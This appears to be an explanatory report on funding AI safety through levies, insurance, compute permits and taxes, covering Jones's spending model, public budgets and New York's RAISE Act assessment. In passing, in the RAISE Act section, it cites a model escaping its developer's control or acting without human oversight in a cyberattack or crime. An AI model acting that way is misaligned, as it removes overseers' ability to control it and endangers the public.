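# Paying for AI safety through levies, insurance and prices on computing power

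## What a levy, a premium or a permit needs in order to price a risk

Several kinds of charge could make AI companies pay for safety research, public oversight and the harm their systems do. Governments could tax the companies' revenue or the computing power they use, sell them tradable permits, or require them to buy insurance. Courts can order them to pay damages. Investors could put up money through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a defined disaster happens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists 34 options for American local, state and federal government alone, including taxes on data-centre electricity and robotaxis.

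The schemes address a gap between who gains from AI and who is harmed by it. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, earns the revenue from a powerful model. If criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such harms as a market failure that may leave companies with too little reason to invest in safety, and finds the incentive even weaker where harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

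*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values a risky AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that spread. The formula covers only the investor's own gains and losses, so it leaves out losses to other people unless somebody makes the investor pay for them.

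Safety research has the opposite problem, because the developer that funds it pays the full cost while rivals and the public share the benefit. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that, for this reason, no single company will fully fund common standards, evaluation tools or systems for reporting incidents. Competition makes the problem worse, since a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind one that spends on speed.

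### Three aims

A charge on AI developers can raise money for research and oversight, change what developers do, or compensate the people their systems hurt. Discussions of AI taxes often fail to separate these aims. Faivre and Cen distinguish three similar aims, but the one corresponding to compensation is broader and includes retraining and education as well as payments to those who lost out.

Suppose a government charges two frontier developers a flat $10 million a year each. One spends six months testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, while the other releases its model the day training ends. The charge raises $20 million for oversight, twice the maximum that Congress provided for fiscal year 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. But it gives neither developer a reason to test more, because testing doesn't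 change what they owe. A tax on profits has much the same weakness. Faivre and Cen observe that taxing the profits of generative AI products may do little to change how firms gather training data.

Nor does the $20 million reach anyone whom the models have harmed, unless the statute directs it there.

Each aim also requires measuring something different. A charge meant to raise money can be based on any quantity that officials can count and firms cannot easily hide. A charge meant to change behaviour has to go down when the developer takes more care, so Faivre and Cen find the case for a corrective tax strongest where the thing taxed is closest to the harmful activity. Compensation requires proof of who harmed whom and how badly, and that proof may often be missing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is optimistic about insurance as a regulator of frontier AI, but predicts that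 without significant changes to liability law, developers would escape liability for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because nobody could establish the cause.

### Basic terms

A levy is a charge that a defined group of firms must pay to fund a stated purpose. American tobacco companies, for example, pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco.

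A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the cost of the harm that an activity does to others, so that the firm responsible bears that cost. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. If each tonne of a factory's smoke does $40 of damage to the neighbours, the tax is $40 a tonne, and the factory will cut every tonne that it can cut for less. The factory may also pass the tax on to customers, but this can still reduce smoke because customers buy less when prices rise.

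Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses. A warehouse that each year has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million fire and a 10 percent chance of a $20,000 flood has an expected loss of $12,000 a year. An insurance premium is the price of passing such losses to an insurer. The insurer starts from the expected loss and adds its running costs, its profit and a margin for error, so the warehouse owner might pay $15,000.

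Moral hazard means that people have less incentive to prevent a loss when somebody else will bear it. For example, a building owner may stop servicing the sprinklers because the insurer will pay for fire damage. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by inspecting, charging careless customers more, and making customers pay part of each loss.

A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might award, so the threat of those damages does not fully deter it. If a company worth $10 million has a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 million. But the company can lose at most $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000.

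Even a large firm cannot pay for a large enough harm. The AI developer Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus, according to a Reuters account cited in the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026). The piece objects that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that a firm can pay for harm afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a liability due only after an existential event is useless, because nobody would be alive to pay it.

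### Why a tonne of carbon dioxide can carry a price

Many AI proposals borrow from carbon pricing, which works as well as it does because carbon dioxide has properties that make it suitable for pricing. In *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach (2023) asks why American environmental law often uses tradable permits while other areas of law hardly use them, and he takes carbon dioxide as his example of a good candidate for them.

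Regulators can measure carbon dioxide at the chimney, but they can often work out emissions from fuel invoices instead, because emissions track fuel use almost one for one. A tonne also does about the same climate damage whoever emits it, because the gas mixes evenly through the atmosphere. A tonne from a coal plant in Ohio contributes as much as a tonne from a car in China. Hot, poor countries will suffer more than cold, rich ones, but the tonne still works as a unit because this difference doesn't depend on where the gas was emitted.

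Tonnes of emissions can also be added together, and the harm depends on the total, so a government can cap the total and let permit trading determine who emits. In Weisbach's example, two plants each emit 100 units and the government wants to halve the sum, so it gives each plant permits for 50. One plant can cut emissions more cheaply than the other, so it cuts to 25 and sells its spare permits to the other, which emits 75. Total emissions are still 100 units, but the cuts cost less than if both plants had cut to 50. A tax set at the resulting permit price would produce the same split.

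Now suppose the two plants emit a poison that kills whatever lives nearby once a plant's emissions pass 50. The same trade leaves the total at 100 but puts one neighbourhood well over the safe limit. Weisbach calls this a hot spot. The total harm depends on which plant emits the poison, so trading can increase the harm even if total emissions stay within the cap.

Wetland trading has failed in a different way. American builders who destroy a wetland can buy replacement acres from one of more than 4,000 wetland banks. Acres are easy to count, add and trade, but two wetlands of the same size can differ greatly in how much floodwater they hold or how well they purify it. The legal scholars James Salzman and J.B. Ruhl, whose work Weisbach reviews, concluded that trading acre for acre had led to a loss of what wetlands actually provide. Their studies predate a 2008 reform of the rules, but the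 mechanism they describe still exists.

### AI risk against the same properties

Compute, the computing work that goes into training or running AI systems, is the closest equivalent AI has to the tonne in carbon markets. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) argues for permits in compute because firms already meter, log and bill it. He also concedes that "Compute is not harm", and that mismatch accounts for most of the difficulty in using compute to price risk.

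To price a risk, a levy, a premium or a permit first needs a way to measure it. Officials can count compute, but they need to price expected harm. Faivre and Cen judge that for catastrophic risks, capability, probability and expected harm are inherently speculative. Incident records and safety tests give at best a partial measure of that harm. A climate regulator is also uncertain how much damage a tonne of emissions does, but can at least say how many tonnes each plant emitted last year.

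Compute meets the requirement of equal harm per unit less well. The same amount of compute can train a model that predicts the shapes of proteins or one that finds holes in bank software, and a developer can release either with strong safeguards or none. Trading could therefore create hot spots, where risk is concentrated. For example, two developers might each start with permits for 50 units of training compute and trade until one holds 75. If danger grows faster than the size of a training run, as it might once models pass some threshold of ability, the trade raises expected harm even though total compute stays within the cap.

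When models can each cause a separate loss, their expected losses add, but the total doesn't show how much could be lost in a single year. Suppose ten models each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a separate $1 billion loss. Their expected losses total $100 million a year, whether or not the models have anything in common. If they fail independently, most years bring no loss and a bad year usually brings one. If all ten rest on one flawed base model and fail only together, each year has a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss and otherwise brings none. An insurer with $3 billion in reserve would very probably survive any one year in the independent case, but the shared failure would bankrupt it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues flag this exposure, because many industries now build on the same few models. Expected losses don't add for a disaster that can happen only once, such as human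 extinction, because a second developer can't cause the same loss again.

The harm from AI also probably does not rise steadily with the number of dangerous models, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide adds slightly to warming. Preventing one dangerous model may make almost no difference if a rival releases an equivalent a month later, or a great deal of difference if the developer that held back was the only one close to some hazardous ability.

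A charge on AI risk must fall when the developer reduces the risk. Carbon pricing meets this requirement automatically, because a plant that burns less fuel does less harm and pays less. But a developer that spends months looking for dangerous behaviour in its model lowers the risk without using less compute. Testing also uses compute, so a broad enough compute tax would charge the developer for that testing.

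A usable risk unit would therefore be a quantity that regulators can measure before harm occurs, that represents roughly the same expected harm for every developer, that can be added across firms, and that falls when a developer makes its systems safer. Compute can be measured in advance, and raw counts of it can be added across firms. To meet the other two conditions, Christoph proposes a risk weight, a multiplier that lowers the permit requirement for developers whose safeguards do well in independent evaluations. Environmental regulators have used similar exchange rates, under which a more harmful source must surrender more permits for each unit it emits. But setting the multiplier requires an estimate of expected harm, which counting compute was meant to avoid. Faivre and Cen raise a related concern about tax exemptions for good benchmark scores, which a firm may earn while changing little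 about the underlying danger.

Unlike a tax, a permit system also needs enough traders. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, covers around 11,000 sources, but only a few firms develop frontier AI.

### Pricing without a physical unit

A risk can be priced without a physical unit to measure it. Fire insurers, for example, estimate risk in money, using records of past claims and building features associated with high or low claims. The resulting prices can change how policyholders behave. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe commercial property owners in disaster-prone areas who responded to rising premiums by putting on new roofs and accepting larger deductibles to get better terms. Cyber insurers likewise charge less to firms with good security and refuse to cover some with poor security.

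Bank regulation relies on conventions. Regulators require a bank to fund a certain fraction of its assets with shareholders' money, and they commonly give riskier assets a higher weight. These weights don't measure anything physical, and scholars dispute both the right fraction and how to calculate it, yet Weisbach reports that most of them want some version of the rule. He is also fairly hopeful about tradable credits for vehicle safety, perhaps with deaths per mile driven as the measure. The acid-rain market is encouraging too. Analysts feared that national trading in sulphur dioxide permits would create pollution hot spots, but none appeared, because the most worrying plants were old and turned out to be the cheapest to replace.

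Buildings burn, cars crash and loans go bad every year, so the prices in these examples can be checked against actual losses and corrected. The same could happen for harms such as bad chatbot advice or leaks of private data as claims accumulate, though Moreira Tomei and colleagues list obstacles even there, including opaque systems and unsettled liability law. The worst AI risks are catastrophes that have never happened, so there are no claims to check a price against. An insurer that charges too little loses its own money, which gives it a strong reason to examine its customers closely, whereas a regulator that sets a risk weight too low loses nothing directly and leaves the public with the extra risk. The missing unit is therefore a serious problem for tradable permits, a smaller one for premiums on ordinary losses, and hardly a problem for a levy meant only to raise revenue.

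Weisbach points out that every form of regulation relies on some proxy for harm, so a price on a rough proxy should be compared with the rule it would replace. Christoph is therefore too quick to claim that imperfect pricing "still outperforms no pricing at all". A flat ban on destroying wetlands, for example, might protect them better than trade in acres, though at a higher cost. By the same reasoning, a compute charge added to existing safety rules is fairly easy to justify, but it would be much harder to justify if developers could pay it instead of following those rules.

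## How much spending on AI risk could be justified: Charles Jones's estimate

A levy that funds safety research needs a revenue target. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much a country should be willing to spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. His estimates reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on each death avoided when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

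*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to a 1 percent chance of death from AI. One percent of $10 million is $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the disaster could come at some point in the next two decades, the country can spread the payment over twenty years, at roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

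The calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley had already argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending to prevent catastrophes without counting future generations.

### The model

The $100,000 is what a person would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may remove only part of it. Jones deals with this in a model that he set out in a draft of March 2025. A typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. After T years there is a single chance of extinction, with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

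u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, that consumption brings now. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if the disaster doesn't happen, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the value of spending that dollar on safety, which is the resulting fall in the probability of extinction, −δ′(x), multiplied by the discounted value of surviving. As long as the right side is larger, the person should keep shifting money from consumption to safety.

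To get numbers out of this, Jones has to say how spending changes the risk. He assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, N is the number of people each spending x, and α governs how quickly their total spending works. With no spending the risk is δ₀. With unlimited spending, (1 − φ)δ₀ remains.

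Since α is hard to picture, Jones derives it from ξ (xi), the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it. The formula is αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ). In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. A year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent.

Jones uses the utility function u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where c is consumption and ū is a constant representing the value of being alive at all. He sets θ at 2, so each further cut in consumption lowers utility by more than the last, and he discounts the future by 1 percent a year.

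He then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
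| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

### Results

At the baseline values in Jones's draft, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best level to 8.3 percent of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9 percent. Counting the welfare of a future population as large as today's raises the best level to 29.5 percent.

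Justified spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulation, and spending at least 1 percent is justified in 65.1 percent of the runs. When Jones lets the initial risk range up to 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent. The published chapter's main claim is that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent, or $100 billion.

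In 33.1 percent of the runs the best spending is zero. This happens when, approximately,

ξ · T · WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is what people would give to be rid of all the removable risk, as a fraction of one year's GDP. At the baseline WTP is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Make the risk five times smaller, or the money five times less effective, and it drops to 0.6, so even the first dollar is better spent on something else.

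The 65 percent is the share of Jones's chosen ranges that supports heavy spending, not the probability that heavy spending is right. Different ranges would give a different share.

### Ten years of spending against one year of cost

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the short calculation. By Jones's figure, people would make a one-time payment of 60 percent of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. But the baseline spending of 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years totals nearly 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

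The problem seems to be inconsistent units. The risk function counts all ten years of spending, but the model weighs the value of life against the consumption lost in a single year. Jones measures that value as 180 years of consumption, at about $56,000 a year per American. His August slides use the same figures.

Counting the cost of all ten years of spending removes T from the zero-spending condition. The left side of the condition then falls to about 0.4 at the baseline, so optimal spending there is zero. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent the optimal amount is roughly 8 percent of GDP a year. The risk never exceeds 2 percent in the main simulation, so optimal spending would be zero in most of its runs.

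A break-even calculation avoids the problem. Spending $100 billion comes to about $290 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers everyone's chance of death by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. Jones's baseline assumptions give a reduction of only about 0.001 points for that money, which is too little to justify it. The spending would break even if the first money spent reduced risk about three times as much as he assumes. That is quite possible in a small field where the best projects may still lack funds, though nobody has shown it.

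### The weakest inputs

Jones's 1 percent figure for existential risk is lower than the median estimate in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording of the question. On the corrected arithmetic, the country should spend nothing if the risk is 1 percent and several percent of GDP if it is 5 percent.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that much can be concluded from the survey. He lists framing and overconfidence among the likely biases, and quotes a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who complained that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Researchers who know how to train models may have no special skill at forecasting extinction.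 These doubts don't necessarily favour spending less. Lashkari also raises the possibility that a society unsure of the probability should plan for the worst plausible value, which could increase the amount of spending that is justified.

The effect of money on the risk is even less certain. Jones gives ξ a range of 0 to 99 percent, in effect admitting that nobody knows its value. Alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) has no track record from which economists could estimate what a dollar of it achieves.

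The value of life in Jones's estimate is less certain than it looks, because it comes from risks that kill people separately. Chevalier's published comment, *Existential AI risk* (2025), tests it against spending on asteroid defence, where a disaster could also kill everyone at once. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to cut the chance of a country-destroying strike by about 12 in a million over ten years. Spread over 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses after allowing for the ten years before the risk arrives.

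Chevalier's figure shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may be too little. Only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, so public indifference is a poor explanation for any underspending. She suggests that the public struggles to judge very small probabilities, and expects this to be worse for AI because people disagree about the probability.

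### What governments and others spend now

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded public body for testing advanced AI models. The British science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. A September 2026 column in Mint also put its annual budget at about £66 million, but reported that it received £240 million in 2025. That amount is the planned total for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

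Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts its funding at $11 million, with a request for $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Jones's 1 percent of GDP is about 28,000 times the current funding. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which received $56 million for all its AI work in fiscal year 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how, by November 2026, the center had a new name and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research.

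The federal AI security center may get more money. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti.

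Estimates for foundations and companies are much weaker. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner use a separate model to reach a conclusion similar to Jones's, but they describe present spending only as "close to zero dollars". A forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that spending should be more than a thousand times higher (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). If the right level is Jones's 1 percent, that would put total spending below about $310 million a year, but the post is weak evidence.

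Company spending on safety is also hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the cost could be counted as either safety or product spending. Even if the true total were $3 billion, ten times the post's implied ceiling, it would still be about a hundredth of the amount represented by Jones's 1 percent.

### Could the field use the money?

A columnist in DT Next points out that Jones doesn't explain how anyone would spend $300 billion a year, and suggests salaries for top computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. Existing plans are much smaller. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for the readiness work that the government's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Jones's cautious figure of $100 billion is more than a thousand times that amount.

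In the model, only total spending matters, so a dollar spent in the first month does as much good as a dollar spent in the ninth year. In practice, timing matters because experienced safety researchers are scarce. A sudden, large increase in funding would mostly raise their pay until universities and laboratories had trained more of them. Computing power is easier to buy in bulk, but researchers still have to design the experiments.

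The Covid comparison suggests that a country could also use up such sums by delaying risky models. Most of the 4 percent of GDP was output that people gave up by staying at home. Delaying models would likewise reduce output, with no need to hire anyone. Jones's slides list slowing down among the possible strategies. But his model takes the growth of income from AI as given and treats safety spending as a separate choice, while slowing down would affect both. Lashkari objects that most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. Delay would also postpone cures and economic growth, and the model leaves out those losses.

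### Who would pay

In the model, one typical person pays for safety and gets the benefit, so it can't be used to work out how to divide the bill among frontier developers, chip makers, taxpayers and other countries. Jones thinks competition leads companies to spend too little on safety, and he described their position to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments face a similar temptation to let others pay. Chevalier points out that if rich countries fund alignment research, other countries benefit from the lower risk for free, and some might develop AI faster if the United States held back. The benefit to Americans alone could still justify a national levy, because Jones's $10 million figure values only American lives. A levy on developers would raise the money more directly than general taxation, but some developers could move abroad or lose business to foreign rivals.

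Jones ends his draft by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run their models, and spend the revenue on safety research. His estimate of the best safety budget wouldn't set the rate of such a tax, because a Pigouvian tax depends on how much harm the next chip does, not on how much risk the next dollar of research removes. A tax high enough to discourage dangerous training could raise far more than researchers can use, or very little if developers bought fewer chips.

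## New York's charge on large AI developers

New York has enacted a small levy on the largest frontier AI developers. From 1 January 2027, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires them to register with the state and pay the running costs of the office that oversees them. The charge is one sentence in an act that is mostly about disclosure.

The legislature passed the original bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers, signed the bill that December, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final version, S8828, replaced the original text and took its thresholds from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which has no comparable charge.

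### Who has to pay

The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. In the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers pay the charge. These are companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

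Revenue of every kind counts towards the $500 million threshold, so a company can exceed it through advertising alone, even if its AI products earn nothing. Money from investors doesn't count, so a start-up that has raised billions but has few sales falls below the threshold, however capable its model is.

The developers' duties centre on "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes information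 available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage.

This definition sets out which dangers a developer must report on, but it couldn't serve as a unit for measuring risk. It puts a disaster that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills a million, and the bill has no scale for how likely either is. The definition also excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents.

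Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

### The assessment clause

Under section 1428 of the bill, large developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to defray the operating expenses of administering the obligations the article imposes. The New York Department of Financial Services will invoice them for these assessments. It already recovers much of its budget this way from the banks and insurers it supervises.

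The chargeable expenses include "all direct and indirect costs". Direct costs would presumably include the staff who read incident reports, the computer system that receives them and the lawyers who write the rules. Indirect costs would be a share of the department's overheads. The clause extends to every obligation in the article, although Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the charge more narrowly, as covering the cost of administering the disclosure obligations. It is less clear whether the clause also covers the costs of the Attorney General, who enforces parts of the act and announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026.

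The department will have to keep careful accounts. It is administering the RAISE Act through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which Hochul wants to become the state's central authority on digital safety. The act is only the office's first job, according to the governor's release, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium* (EIN Presswire). If DIGIT later takes on children's use of social media, for example, the clause gives it no power to bill AI developers for that work. An argument seems likely over how much of the office's rent and management costs should count toward the RAISE Act.

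Pro rata means "in proportion", but the bill doesn't specify in proportion to what. The department could divide the cost according to each firm's revenue, its number of New York users, its number of models, or the hours department staff spend on it. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to settle the question.

DIGIT had announced very little about money by late 2026. In September Hochul named Marc Gilman as deputy director for the act and DIGIT's first full-time employee. The accompanying list of developers' duties, as reported by the radio station WRFA, includes "pay assessments" but gives no amount. DIGIT opened its registration portal in November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from the end of that month, advises developers to track assessment payments but also gives no amount.

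As far as these accounts show, no one has yet set the rate, the basis for dividing the cost, the date of the first invoice or the total to be recovered. The bill itself contains no ceiling on the charge.

The best clue to the total is a report by the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua that New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act. This figure is secondhand, and the department may eventually bill a different sum. The $10.4 million is close to the $11 million that Gates and Szakal give for CAISI, the federal testing center.

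A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If a firm doesn't pay on time, the office can hold a hearing and then impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which might mean that the firm pays twice or only that it pays what it owed. A firm that fails to file its statement, or to correct false information in it, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered firms would work.

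### A hypothetical bill

Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and the department splits this equally among five firms, so that each owes $4 million. For a firm at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.8 percent of revenue. For a firm with revenue of $65 billion, it is about 0.006 percent. The smaller firm therefore pays 130 times as much relative to its revenue.

If the department divided the same $20 million in proportion to revenue, and the five firms had combined revenue of $150 billion, the small firm would owe about $67,000 and the large one about $8.7 million. This is fairer in one sense, but a company would also pay more for AI oversight when its revenue from other businesses, such as advertising, grew.

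Neither formula depends on how dangerous a firm's models are, so the charge gives a developer no more reason to test them than a flat fee would. A careful firm and a careless one both owe $4 million under the equal split, and the careful firm could easily owe more under the revenue split if it sells more.

The charge is only weakly tied to risk. A firm that causes incidents makes work for the office, but if one firm's incident adds $1 million to the office's costs, an equal split charges that firm only $200,000 and its four competitors the rest. The bill doesn't include harm to the public. Charging by hours of staff time would tie the bill more closely to each firm's conduct, but it could also penalize firms that report problems readily, because they would take up more of the office's time than firms that keep quiet.

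The act relies on penalties to change behaviour. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, misleads the public about risk or fails to report an incident. These penalties are small for a company with revenue in the billions, and a developer that follows a weak framework doesn't incur them.

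### Oversight money and research money

New York's assessment pays for oversight, such as an official checking whether a developer followed its published framework. Nothing in the clause allows the department to use the money for research grants. That excludes research into how to detect deception in a language model, for example, though the results could help every developer and regulator.

From 2028 the office must publish an annual report that includes whatever information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and it could reasonably bill developers for a study needed for the report. A general programme of alignment research would be much harder to defend as a cost of administering the act.

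New York is paying for research separately from its charge on developers. In November 2026 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre will bring together more than 80 scientists, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

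The centre has $55 million, none of it from the levy. According to the governor's earlier release, EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, $30 million is a gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million is research capital from SUNY. Capital normally pays for buildings and equipment. If the centre spent the gift evenly over ten years, it would have $3 million a year, or less than $40,000 for each of 80 scientists. Presumably many of them already have university salaries, or the centre expects to raise more.

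The two budgets may not stay separate. According to The Paypers, the centre will work with DIGIT to review the safety frameworks that companies submit. Those reviews are plausibly part of administering the act, so if DIGIT paid the centre for them, it could probably recover the cost from developers. Levy money would then go to a centre that also does research, but would pay only for its oversight work. The state has not announced such an arrangement.

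### Two levies already in operation

Article 43 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer counterpart to New York's charge. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay an annual fee towards the European Commission's cost of supervising them. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services according to their average monthly users. The estimate for 2024 was about €45 million. No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income.

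Because the cap is based on net income, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and the profitable platforms cover its share. Meta complained about this. The same rule would work badly for AI developers, because a company can have tens of billions in revenue and still lose money while it builds data centres. The public or its rivals would then pay for its supervision.

Counting users can leave out a developer's most capable model, which the developer may keep for internal work. Such a model has no outside users but still falls under the RAISE Act's quarterly reporting on internal use.

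Meta and TikTok also challenged their EU fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, which were addressed to the individual companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court did not strike down the duty to pay, and it left the annulled decisions in effect temporarily to give the Commission time to correct the procedure.

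DIGIT could face a similar challenge if it billed developers using an unpublished formula. New York agencies generally have to put their rules through public notice and comment, and "pro rata" leaves the department much to decide. Publishing the formula as a regulation before sending the first bill would be the obvious precaution.

Britain's gambling levy pays for research directly. Since April 2025, licensed gambling operators have owed a fixed percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly the stakes they take minus the winnings they pay out. Online betting and casino firms pay 1.1 percent, betting shops 0.5 percent and some other operators as little as 0.1 percent. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, with half for treatment, 30 percent for prevention and 20 percent for research. Operators pay separate licence fees, which fund the regulator.

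The levy replaced a system in which operators had to contribute but could choose how much, and some gave token amounts. The Gambling Commission now collects the money, and UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, handles the research programme, so firms can't pick the researchers who study them.

The British rates roughly reflect risk. The government charged online firms more partly because their products are more strongly associated with harmful gambling, and partly because they cost less to run. But the rate depends on the type of business, so a betting site that intervenes early when a customer is losing heavily pays the same percentage as one that sends him another free bet. An AI levy could likewise charge more for, say, models that write code than for models that only translate, if officials could agree on the categories. It still wouldn't reward individual developers for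 taking more care.

A levy on a percentage of revenue also raises far more than cost recovery does. Even at the lowest British rate, 0.1 percent, a developer with revenue of $65 billion would owe $65 million, against $4 million in the hypothetical New York bill. A fifth of that $65 million would provide $13 million for research. The RAISE Act gives the department no authority to impose such a levy. New York's courts expect a regulatory fee to be reasonably related to the cost of regulating, and a larger charge for general purposes would be a tax, which the legislature would have to impose itself.

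### Objections to the levy

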